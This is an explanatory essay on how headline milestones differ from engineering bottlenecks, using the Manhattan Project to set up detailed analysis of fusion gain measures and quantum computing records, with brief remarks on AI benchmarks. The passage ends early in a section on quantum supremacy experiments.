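# Headline milestones and engineering bottlenecks in fusion, quantum computing and AI

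## What are a headline milestone and an engineering bottleneck?

A headline milestone is a publicised result or record that outsiders take as a sign of a technology's overall progress. An engineering bottleneck is the part of a system that currently limits the whole, so that improving anything else changes little. Governments, investors and newspapers mostly follow a technology through its milestones, while the people building it spend most of their time and money on its bottlenecks. The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, is useful for comparing the two because historians have a detailed record of its most famous experiment and a breakdown of its spending.

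### Chicago Pile-1 and the cost of the bomb

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and a team at the University of Chicago started the first artificial nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in an abandoned squash court. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The reaction sustains itself if k, the average number of further splits each split causes, is at least 1. The pile held about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide in almost 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, k reached 1.0006 and the pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt.

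That settled whether a chain reaction could run in ordinary uranium. A bomb, though, needs kilograms of fissile material, which can carry an explosive chain reaction. The project had two candidates. One was uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated from the common form. The other was plutonium, which reactors at Hanford in Washington State made out of uranium. A reactor's plutonium output rises in step with its power, and Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, worked out what this meant for Fermi's pile. Making a kilogram a day takes a reactor of 500,000 to 1,500,000 kilowatts. The Chicago pile never ran above 200 watts, and at that power Smyth put the wait for one bomb at 70,000 years or more. (His own figures give about 7,000 years per kilogram at best, so he seems to have had a bomb of ten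 kilograms or so in mind.)

Hanford's B Reactor had a design power of 250 million watts, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor*. That is more than a million times the power of the Chicago pile, which had no cooling system or radiation shield, so engineers learned little about either from it. Smyth lists the problems they had to solve. The plant needed as much water as a fair-sized city. Aluminium looked like the only usable metal for the cooling pipes, but nobody knew whether it would resist corrosion until the plant had run for some time. Sealing the uranium slugs in protective cans turned out to be one of the hardest problems. Chemists had to plan a factory that would extract grams of plutonium a day from tons of uranium, based on experiments with half a milligram. Smyth wrote that in peacetime "no engineer or scientist in his right mind" would scale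 up so far in one step.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce fissile material. The project had cost $1,890 million by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts $1,188 million of that (62.9%) at Oak Ridge, $390 million (20.6%) at Hanford and $74 million (3.9%) at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that some 80% went on the fissile material plants. The share depends on what one counts. The separation plants and Hanford come to 74%, and adding Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities brings it to 82%. According to Atomic Archive, the builders of the Chicago pile used to joke about spending a million and a half dollars of public money. If that figure was accurate, the pile cost less than 0.1% of the total.

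Spending is only a rough guide to where a bottleneck lies, since a cheap problem can also hold up everything. But it does explain why the famous experiment and most of the effort were in different places. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, says the physics still gets most of the attention partly because scientific adventures make better stories than the construction of very large buildings. Secrecy also played a part. The government could release much of the basic physics because physicists around the world already knew it, but the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering stayed classified.

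### Weakest links and Amdahl's law

A project's bottleneck changes over time. In early 1942 impure materials held up the chain reaction, because impurities absorb neutrons. Smyth reports that the commercial uranium oxide available at the end of 1941 gave a k of about 0.87. Purer oxide raised it to 0.98 by May 1942, and a further purification step raised it to 1.007 in July. Uranium metal stayed scarce for most of the year, which delayed the pile further. The chain reaction followed within weeks of the suppliers catching up, and the bottleneck for the whole project became producing plutonium and uranium-235 in quantity.

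A small calculation shows why work on anything other than the bottleneck achieves so little. Take a machine that runs only if its motor, its gearbox and its control unit all work, and suppose they fail independently of one another. The motor works with probability 0.99, the gearbox with probability 0.9 and the control unit with probability 0.1. The machine then works with probability

0.99 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.089, or 8.9% of the time.

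Engineers who raise the gearbox from 0.9 to 0.99 remove nine tenths of its failures, perhaps a record for gearboxes, but the machine still works only 9.8% of the time. If they instead raise the control unit from 0.1 to a mediocre 0.5, the machine works 44.6% of the time. While the control unit stays at 0.1, the machine can't work more than 10% of the time, even with a perfect motor and gearbox. Adding one percentage point to any part's probability raises the machine's by the product of the other parts' probabilities, in percentage points. At the starting values, a point on the control unit therefore adds nine times as much as a point on the gearbox.

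The model is crude because it leaves out spare parts, people who notice a fault and step in, and failures that come in clusters. Redundancy can make a weak part tolerable without improving the part itself. But the lopsidedness remains in any system that needs every part.

Amdahl's law is the counterpart for speed. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up sets a limit on the speed of the whole. If a fraction p of the job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

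1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a job takes ten hours and a new tool applies to half of it, so p is 0.5. If the tool does that half ten times faster, the job takes five and a half hours, a speedup of 1.8. An infinitely fast tool would still leave the other five hours, so the speedup would be only 2. For a tenfold speedup, even an infinitely fast tool would have to cover 90% of the job.

Economists apply the same idea to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up sharply only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come later. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown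 at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The benefit of automation therefore comes mainly from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster. The size of the effect is open to dispute, and their numbers are preliminary.

An attacker can break a chain that needs every link by breaking just one, so Jones concludes that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and still speed up its risks. An AI system that excels only at software could do great damage through the network of a bank or a virology laboratory. A milestone in one narrow skill may therefore be a good sign of coming danger even if it is a poor sign of coming prosperity.

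### Possible, reliable, affordable

People often take a milestone to mean that a technology works when the experiment supports a narrower claim. A result can show that something is possible, meaning it has happened at least once; reliable, meaning it happens nearly every time someone tries under ordinary conditions; or affordable at scale, meaning someone can produce as much as the purpose requires at a price the buyer will pay.

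Chicago Pile-1 showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible, but B Reactor ran into a reliability problem that could not have appeared at the pile's half a watt. B Reactor first went critical on 26 September 1944, and its power soon began to fall and recover because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had given it more capacity than the design required. According to McDonald's *Reactor B at the Hanford Engineer Works*, the operators used that spare capacity to push the reactor beyond its planned load and overcome the xenon. The Hanford Site's *B Reactor* records that the reactor reached full power the following February. Smyth notes that DuPont had also built the plant without a true pilot plant, since the intermediate reactor at Clinton, Tennessee, used air cooling instead of water and had a planned capacity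 of only 1,000 kilowatts.

Affordability depends on the buyer. Brookings gives an average cost of $5 billion, in 1996 prices, for each of the four bombs the Manhattan Project produced by August 1945. A government at war paid that, but a company using the same physics to sell electricity could not have stayed in business at anything like those costs. Some things never become affordable. Physicists can turn other elements into gold in a particle accelerator, but the gold costs vastly more than mined gold.

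Ord (2022) makes a similar distinction in a study of the steps to the atomic bomb. For each method of separating uranium-235, Ord lists learning the technique and carrying out the separation as different steps, and grades every step by how many of the major powers could have managed it. This distinction fits Wellerstein's judgement that the Germans were not very far behind in scientific understanding but never came close to an industrial bomb programme.

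### Proxies, validity and lead time

A proxy is something people measure because they cannot directly measure what they want to know. Fermi's group could not test a full-size pile until they had enough uranium, so they built small ones. They put a neutron source at the bottom of each, recorded how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height, and used that rate to calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same pattern. The k of 1.007 from July 1942 was a good proxy for whether a full-size pile would run, since the full-size pile did run in December.

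Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A written exam on road signs is a valid test of whether a learner knows the signs, but a poor test of whether the learner can drive. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome outside the test, as when pupils with higher marks in a school-leaving exam go on to get better degrees. A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. The number of books in a child's home, for example, may forecast school marks fairly well, but it isn't a test of what the child can do. A measure can also forecast one outcome but not another. Physicists could use k to predict the chain reaction, but not when a bomb would be ready.

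Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are rewarded for improving it. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will soon keep calls short, and some customers will have to ring twice.

Lead time is the interval between a warning sign and the event it warns of. Chicago Pile-1 first ran just over 31 months before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945. B Reactor, which made plutonium for Trinity, started less than ten months before the test. A later sign is usually more certain but leaves less time to act. There was also no sign to watch for just before Trinity. As Smyth points out, a lump of fissile material below a certain mass does not explode at all, so a small test explosion was impossible and the first explosion was full-sized.

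### Fusion, quantum computing and AI

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and engineers hope to make electricity from it. Its headline result is a laser shot on 7 April 2025 at the US National Ignition Facility in California. The shot released 8.6 megajoules after the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to the target, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). The ratio of these two figures, 4.13, leaves out the electricity the lasers used.

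A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It should be far faster than ordinary computers at a few kinds of problem, including simulating molecules and breaking much of today's encryption. The headline result is quantum supremacy, which means performing a defined task that no existing ordinary computer can perform in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson judges in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that sampling experiments had clearly reached that point by about 2024, while the real goal remains a large machine that corrects its own errors.

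In AI, the usual headline is a record score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether AI systems can repair real software. Most people, though, want to know how much useful or harmful work a system can do outside the test.

A milestone in any of these fields can make a technology seem closer or further away than it is. Someone who heard in December 1942 that Chicago Pile-1 had produced a chain reaction might have expected a bomb within months, while someone who applied Smyth's calculation to the pile's 200-watt output might have concluded that a bomb was 70,000 years away. Both would have been wrong, because the timing depended on factories that the Army was already arranging to build.

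Factoring, a well-known milestone in quantum computing, makes progress look smaller than it is. In 2001 a quantum computer factored 15 into 3 and 5, and by August 2025 none had properly factored 21. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, explains the gap by counting entangling gates, the operations that link two qubits and cause much of the error. The circuit for 15 needs about 20 of them, while the circuit for 21 needs 2,405. For 15, six of the eight multiplications in the algorithm are multiplications by 1, which need no gates. Of the other two, the first needs very few gates because its input is known in advance, and the second reduces to a pair of swaps, which also need few gates, because 15 is one less than a power of two. For 21 the machine has to do nearly all the multiplications in full. Some papers claim to have factored 21, but as far as Gidney knows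 they all simplify the circuit in ways that amount to knowing the answer beforehand, so their results lack construct validity as tests of factoring.

The weakest-link sum shows how much gates can improve without changing this record. If each gate works 99% of the time, and counting only gate errors, the circuit for factoring 15 runs without a fault about 82% of the time and the circuit for 21 about three times in a hundred billion. At 99.9%, the figures are 98% and 9%. Aaronson writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that several kinds of quantum computer had passed 99.9% by the end of 2025, a level at or above what error correction needs in theory. The list of factored numbers did not change in the meantime. Gidney advises ignoring the list for now and watching whether error-correcting codes become more reliable as they grow.

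## How far are fusion's gain records from a working power plant?

The record shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) had a gain of 4.13 relative to the laser light that reached the target, but only about 0.03 relative to the electricity that the lasers drew. A power plant needs a high gain by the second measure. It also has to breed its own fuel and run for most of the year, which gain doesn't measure.

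### The Lawson criteria and the triple product

The energy records come from fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in large numbers only in a very hot plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. Each reaction produces a neutron, which carries 80% of the energy and usually flies straight out of the plasma, and a helium nucleus, which carries the other 20%. The helium nucleus is electrically charged, so it can give its energy to the plasma and keep it hot.

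In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a plasma needs in order to produce useful energy. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives a modern derivation. A plasma loses energy as X-rays and is heated by the helium that fusion produces. Both rates rise with the square of the density, so which one is larger depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million degrees, which physicists write as 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the plasma radiates energy faster than the helium can replace it.

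A real plasma also leaks heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma takes to leak as much heat as it holds. In a steady plasma, the heating from outside and from helium has to balance the X-rays and the leakage. Solving that balance for density n times τ gives

nτ = 3T / [(0.2 + 1/Q) × R − X].

Here T is the temperature, R measures how fast the fuel releases fusion energy at that temperature, X measures the X-ray loss, and 0.2 is helium's share of the fusion energy. Q is the fusion power divided by the heating power that the fuel absorbs. The Lawson criteria for a given gain are the required nτ and the corresponding temperature.

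For deuterium and tritium, a gain of 1 requires an nτ of at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, at 26 keV. Ignition, the point at which the plasma needs no outside heating and the gain becomes infinite, requires 1.6 × 10²⁰. Raising the gain from 1 to infinity therefore takes a little more than a sixfold increase in nτ, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 takes more than an eightfold increase. This makes gain an uneven measure of progress, because it changes little while a plasma is far from ignition and then rises steeply.

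Multiplying nτ by the temperature gives the triple product, which researchers use to compare machines across decades. Ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹, a minimum that occurs at 14 keV. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists results for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers that hold plasma in place with magnetic fields. The T-3 tokamak reached 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969, and the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, about 40,000 times as much. No tokamak had beaten TFTR's result by August 2025.

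The triple product alone doesn't determine the gain, though. Longer confinement can make up for lower density, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which an electric current crushes magnetised fuel, has passed a triple product of 10²¹, level with the line for a gain of 1 on a chart of triple products. But its fuel was at 2.6 keV and the line is drawn for about 20 keV, so MagLIF was far below a gain of 1. Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

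### Where each gain draws the boundary

At NIF, 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long and heat its inner wall until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a diamond capsule two millimetres across. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward at nearly 400 kilometres a second and squeezes the frozen fuel to more than 1,000 times its original density. A hot spot at the centre ignites, and the burn spreads outward until the fuel flies apart.

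In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and the fuel released 3.15 MJ, according to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first*. The peer-reviewed paper *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) rounds the yield to 3.1 MJ and gives several gain values for the same shot. The wall-plug figure below assumes 300 MJ of electricity.

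| Gain | Fusion energy divided by | December 2022 shot |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | energy the fuel absorbs | 173 |
| Capsule gain | X-ray energy the capsule absorbs | 12 |
| Scientific gain (target gain) | laser energy delivered to the target | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | electricity drawn | about 0.01 |

These ratios imply that the capsule absorbed about 0.26 MJ and the fuel only 0.018 MJ, less than 1% of what the lasers delivered. Fuel gain therefore shows how well the fuel burned once it had absorbed that energy. Scientific gain also counts the losses between the chamber wall and the fuel, so Wurzel and Hsu prefer it for judging how much of the physics remains unsolved. Wall-plug gain also counts the energy used to run the lasers, or the magnets and heaters in a tokamak.

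Even wall-plug gain counts heat as equal to electricity. Engineering gain corrects for that by dividing the electricity a plant sends to the grid by the electricity it feeds back to run itself. NIF has no turbine, so it has no engineering gain to report.

The electricity that NIF uses per shot is the least certain number here. Physics World and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) both put it at about 300 MJ. Abu-Shawareb writes that the facility typically uses 100 times the laser energy, which would be just over 200 MJ. Physics World also gives the laser's efficiency as 0.5%, which implies about 400 MJ. A reasonable middle figure is 300 MJ, and the full range puts the wall-plug gain of the 2022 shot somewhere between 0.8% and 1.5%.

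People disagree about which measure of gain should count as fusion's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight. Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester called NIF's 2022 shot a "Wright brothers moment". A year earlier, Wurzel and Hsu had reserved the term "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wrights flew, for a wall-plug gain of 1. To meet that standard, NIF would have had to release about a hundred times as much energy.

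### How much electricity would the laser need?

A laser fusion plant has to spend part of its electricity on firing its lasers. That share is the recirculating fraction:

recirculating fraction = 1 / (laser efficiency × thermal efficiency × gain).

Laser efficiency is the share of the laser's electricity that reaches the target as light. Thermal efficiency is the share of the fusion heat that becomes electricity. With a laser efficiency of 10%, a thermal efficiency of 40% and a gain of 100, the laser uses 1 / (0.1 × 0.4 × 100), or 25%, of the electricity the plant generates.

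Suppose a laser fusion plant fires a 2 MJ laser ten times a second, and each shot releases 200 MJ, a gain of 100. The plant produces 2,000 megawatts of heat, which it converts to 800 megawatts of electricity. The lasers use 200 megawatts, leaving 600 to sell. At a gain of 25, the lasers would use all the electricity the plant produced, and that is still 25 times the gain reported as "breakeven" in headlines.

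At 40% efficiency, the 8.6 MJ from NIF's record shot would make 3.44 MJ of electricity. If the lasers drew 300 MJ, they used about 87 times that amount. The ratio is about 60 with the lower estimate of NIF's electricity use and about 116 with the higher one.

The record shot needed 87 times the electricity it could make. A plant with a 10%-efficient laser and a gain of 100 would need only 0.25 times, an improvement by a factor of about 350. The laser accounts for a factor of roughly 14, because NIF's turns only 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target, and the gain accounts for the other 24. A plant needs both improvements. With only the better laser, the record shot would still need six times the electricity it could make, and with only the higher gain it would need 3.6 times. The laser improvement looks easier, since Campbell told Physics World that modern lasers can reach 20%,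 but a plant laser must also combine that efficiency with megajoule pulses many times a second.

Tokamaks need less gain than laser fusion because they turn electricity into plasma heating more efficiently. Wurzel and Hsu put the typical efficiency at 70% for magnetic fusion and 10% for lasers in a future plant, and they estimate that the required gain is about 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for laser fusion. Their rule of thumb is that gain times heating efficiency should reach 10, which corresponds to an engineering gain of about 3.

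Today's tokamaks also fall far short of what a power plant needs. The Joint European Torus (JET) in Oxfordshire drew about 500 megawatts of electricity during its record shot in 2023, while the plasma produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power. These figures come from the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) by John Holdren, a plasma physicist by training and President Obama's science adviser. They give JET a wall-plug gain of 2.3%, compared with roughly 2.9% for NIF's record. NIF's scientific gain is more than ten times that of the JET shot, but their wall-plug gains are close, and the uncertainty about NIF's electricity use is larger than the difference between them.

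Scientific breakeven isn't necessary for every design. A plant could sell power at a gain of only 0.5 if it converted 95% of its output to electricity and used the electricity it fed back to heat the fuel with 90% efficiency, because it would recover nearly all the heating energy. A deuterium-tritium plant can't do this with a steam turbine. It might be possible with fuels that release most of their energy in charged particles, but they need much higher temperatures.

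### NIF's shots since 2022

At first NIF could not reliably match the result of December 2022. Two repeats in 2023 gave gains of 1.9 and about 1. Wurzel and Hsu count eight shots above breakeven up to April 2025, with gains from 1.26 to 4.13. One design produced 5.0 MJ in February 2025 and the record 8.6 MJ in April. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, attributes the increase to a better target and better laser delivery.

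Small changes can greatly alter the yield because the shots sit near the ignition threshold. Between August 2021 and December 2022, the laser energy rose by 8%, the capsule wall became 7% thicker, and the yield went from 1.3 to 3.1 MJ. After the August 2021 shot, the team fired five similar ones, in which uneven compression and the mixing of capsule material into the fuel could cut the yield by factors of about two to five. Even in the December 2022 shot, only 4.3% of the fuel burned.

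The record was still 8.6 MJ in March 2026 (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*). Later shots in 2025 produced 2.4 and 3.6 MJ, but these had other purposes. The 3.6 MJ shot in October exposed weapons-grade plutonium to neutrons to test how a warhead would survive a nuclear encounter. That shot was arguably worth more to NIF's sponsors than a higher gain.

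In the talk *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Brunton (2026), said that debris was damaging the laser's final optics and that delays in refurbishment funding had let the problem grow. The laboratory lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ, below the level of the 2022 shot. In February 2026 it was halfway through refurbishing the 32 worst beamlines and planned to return to 2.05 MJ from the summer. A return to 2.2 MJ would depend on an assessment in the 2027 financial year.

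A larger upgrade will raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ. Brunton expects that, if funded, it will operate in 2032 and yield more than 30 MJ, a gain of about 12. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, announced approval of the upgrade and gave the weapons stockpile as the reason (NNSA, 2026).

### When one record contradicts another

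Fusion's records often come from different shots. JET released 59 MJ in a shot in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023, each a record for the energy from a single fusion experiment. Wurzel and Hsu give their scientific gains as 0.33 and 0.37. JET's best gain, 0.63, dates from a 1997 shot that released about 14 MJ. Between the 1997 and 2023 shots, energy rose about fivefold while gain fell by about 40%.

JET's later campaigns aimed at long pulses and at rehearsing conditions for ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France, rather than at a gain record. A power plant needs gain and duration together, and the JET shots show that a tokamak can reach one without the other.

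Triple product and gain also rank TFTR and JET in opposite orders. TFTR's triple-product record came from a plasma at 43 keV, far hotter than the range where extra temperature helps, and the gain of that shot was 0.16. JET's best shot, at 28 keV, had a triple product of about 4.7 × 10²⁰, some 40% lower, but four times the gain.

At NIF the triple product stops being a useful measure of progress once the fuel ignites. In August 2017 a shot reached a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² and released 0.053 MJ. The August 2021 shot, the first to ignite, reached only 1.6 × 10²² but released 1.3 MJ, about 25 times as much. Ignited fuel heats itself so strongly that it blows apart sooner, which lowers the triple product. The burn lasted 89 trillionths of a second in 2021, against 154 in 2017. Beyond ignition, the yield depends on how far the burn spreads and how much of the surrounding fuel it consumes,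 and the triple product measures neither. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's line on their triple-product charts at the 2021 shot and plot scientific gain instead. For magnetic fusion the triple product remains useful beyond breakeven, provided the temperature stays between about 10 and 30 keV.

Whether the 2021 shot achieved ignition depends on the definition. Its fuel met Lawson's condition because self-heating exceeded the losses, but its target gain was about 0.7. The US National Academies' definition requires more fusion energy than laser energy, which NIF first achieved in December 2022.

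Company records are also harder to interpret because they depend on which competitors are counted. Proctor's *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Fuse Energy Technologies announced the highest neutron yield by any commercial fusion company, 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot. NIF's shot of December 2022 produced 1.12 × 10¹⁸, nearly 900,000 times as many. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" for heating plasma past 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). Tokamaks had passed 40 keV by 1995, so the "first" must refer to a narrower class of machine.

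A low score on these measures doesn't make a company's approach worse. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker plasma results than tokamaks or lasers because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier to build. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important axes, alongside economics and social acceptance. No fusion design has produced electricity for sale, so it is still unknown whether the companies are right about cost.

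### What gain leaves out

Repetition rate is the largest gap for laser fusion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy* describes a plant that fires about 600 targets a minute, or 864,000 a day. NIF fires one or two shots a day, according to Laser Focus World's *The race for laser-driven fusion energy heats up*. If NIF repeated its record shot twice every day, it would release about 200 watts on average.

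Livermore has built a laser, HAPLS, that can fire petawatt pulses ten times a second. But a petawatt describes peak power, which a very short pulse can reach with little energy, so HAPLS doesn't show that a megajoule laser can fire at that rate. An older Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory page, *How IFE Works*, lists the other requirements for a plant laser, including long-lived optics and an efficiency above 10%. The damage at NIF suggests that long-lived optics may be hard to achieve.

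Holdren puts the cost of NIF's targets at around $10,000 each, though his figure isn't recent. At that price, a plant firing ten times a second would spend more than $8 billion a day on targets. In the example above, each shot leaves 60 MJ of electricity to sell, about 17 kilowatt-hours, which would earn 83 cents at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Holdren's estimate that a target can cost no more than a few cents is therefore about right. NIF's best shots have also depended on high-quality capsules. The capsule used in December 2022 had 70 pits on its surface, against 269 on the one from August 2021, and technicians measure such defects one capsule at a time. A plant would need a factory that makes ten targets a second, either to that quality or to a design that tolerates more defects. Livermore says that a newer way of doping the capsule, used in the 2025 records, seems to tolerate mixing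 better.

Tritium is a problem for both laser and magnetic plants. It hardly exists in nature, and a plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 150 grams a day. The plan is to surround the reactor with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so each neutron has to produce slightly more than one new tritium nucleus on average to cover losses. The plant then has to extract the tritium and return it to the fuel while letting almost none escape, because it is radioactive and as hard to contain as ordinary hydrogen. In *Fusion's public-relations drive is obscuring the challenges that lie ahead*, Matthews (2024), who led the upgrade of JET's inner wall, cites a lack of proven solutions for this fuel cycle. ITER will test making tritium from lithium on a small scale.

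The neutrons also weaken most structural materials and make steel and many other metals intensely radioactive, Holdren writes, so a plant might have to replace parts often and by remote control. Gain records give almost no evidence of how long those parts would last. JET's 69 MJ shot lasted six seconds and NIF's fuel burns for less than a billionth of a second, while a plant's wall has to survive for years.

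Heat is a separate threat to the walls, mainly in tokamaks. Instabilities at the plasma's edge, which Matthews compares to solar flares, can vaporise patches of wall. They can also trigger disruptions, in which the plasma releases all its energy at once and puts huge forces on the structure. Both were routine at JET and sometimes melted parts of it. A power plant's plasma would hold about 50 times as much heat as JET's, so an event that JET survived could wreck a plant. ITER will test magnetic coils to suppress the edge instabilities and systems to soften disruptions. Higher gain may worsen the problem, since a plasma that produces more power also holds more heat.

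Availability, the share of time a plant runs, depends on all of these. Matthews calculates that a plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would produce 86 million MJ a day. JET's record of 69 MJ equals 0.07 seconds of that output. Even at one or two shots a day, NIF has had to move its maintenance to midweek to fit in repairs to its optics modules, which weigh a ton each, and Brunton reported that every module exchange so far had needed engineers outside normal hours.

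### ITER and SPARC at the end of 2026

The next large test of gain will come from tokamaks. ITER, a project of 35 countries, aims for a plasma that releases ten times the heating power put into it. Its planned completion date was originally 2016 and had slipped to 2025 by early 2024. According to Matthews, the schedule that replaced it puts scientific operation in 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. SPARC, a smaller machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, aims for a gain of 2. In August 2025, Wurzel and Hsu still listed it as a projection for 2027.

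On those schedules, magnetic fusion will enter 2027 without having reached a scientific gain of 1. If SPARC reaches 2, headlines will probably call it the first tokamak to produce net energy. Wurzel and Hsu think a magnetic plant needs a gain of about 20, roughly ten times what SPARC would have reached and twice ITER's target of 10. SPARC's result would still be strong evidence about whether larger machines will behave as designers expect. Neither machine will settle how a plant breeds its tritium at full scale or how long its walls last, and ITER will run only part of the time.

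### The sceptics' case and the reply

Holdren argues that the remaining problems are not much easier than breakeven, which by his accounting nobody has reached after 70 years. He compares the electricity that goes in with the electricity that could come out, and finds JET about 70 times short of breakeven and NIF about 80. He also doubts that success would make fusion cheap, because the cost of building the plant would dominate, as it does for fission. He would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050. He worries that publicity may lead investors to expect early returns, lock in poor designs, and then abandon the field when the returns don't come.

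In *What's fueling the commercial fusion hype?*, Victor Gilinsky (2024), a physicist who served on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out that the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, left out the lasers' electricity when she announced the 2022 result, and that counting that electricity, the output was about 1% of the input. He adds that even if ITER reaches a gain of 10, it won't be fusion's equivalent of Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor.

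His percentage is sound for 2022, and the 2025 record roughly triples it. The comparison with the Chicago pile is less convincing, at least for lasers. Fermi's pile also produced no useful energy, but it proved that a reaction could sustain itself. Since 2021 NIF has shown that fusion fuel can heat itself faster than it loses heat, which is the nearest laser equivalent. The analogy is weaker for what happened next, because engineers could leave the pile running and scaled up the same basic design to B Reactor within two years, while laser fuel burns for an instant and then needs a new target and another shot.

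Livermore argues that ignition had to come first. Tammy Ma, who now directs its fusion technology institute, told Congress that ignition was "the first major hurdle" for energy from laser fusion, which fits the arithmetic. With a 10% laser and a 40% turbine, no improvement in targets, tritium or walls would let a plant with a gain below 25 produce net electricity. Ma also testified that energy from laser fusion was not then part of US long-term energy research, or of Livermore's own work.

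NIF's designers chose the laser and target to give the best chance of ignition for research, not to save electricity, Abu-Shawareb explains. The main use of that research is maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. The low wall-plug gain is therefore partly a result of using 1990s lasers. The factor of 87 doesn't measure the distance to a power plant, because NIF was never a prototype for one. For the same reason, its record gives evidence about how fuel burns but very little about when a plant might sell electricity.

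The two sides differ less on timing than in tone. Campbell, who praised the 2022 shot highly, thought commercial laser fusion was probably decades away. Matthews cites a European research roadmap in which fusion contributes significantly to the world's energy only in the 22nd century. The outlier was the White House, which in 2022 launched a ten-year plan to speed up commercial fusion.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution. When John Nuckolls proposed laser fusion at Livermore in the 1960s, he predicted that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, the laboratory's director recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Ignition took two million joules. Livermore's earlier Nova laser delivered up to 40,000 joules of ultraviolet light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Beyond Ignition* (2025), and fell far short of ignition.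 NIF reached ignition a decade after its original target date.

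## What did the quantum supremacy experiments prove?

The supremacy experiments showed that an error-prone quantum processor can beat every classical (ordinary) computer at one specially designed task. Google's 2019 claim, the first, no longer holds because classical computers can now do the same task in minutes. Nobody has simulated the largest later runs on a classical computer, but their output has almost no use, and the quantum machines did not correct their errors.

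### Qubits, gates and random circuits

A qubit's state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each is the squared size of its amplitude. Two qubits have four possible results (00, 01, 10 and 11), so they have four amplitudes, and each extra qubit doubles that number. Fifty-three qubits have about 9 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Storing them at two bytes each would take 18 petabytes, but the largest supercomputers of 2019 had less than 3 petabytes of memory, according to Google AI Quantum's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019).

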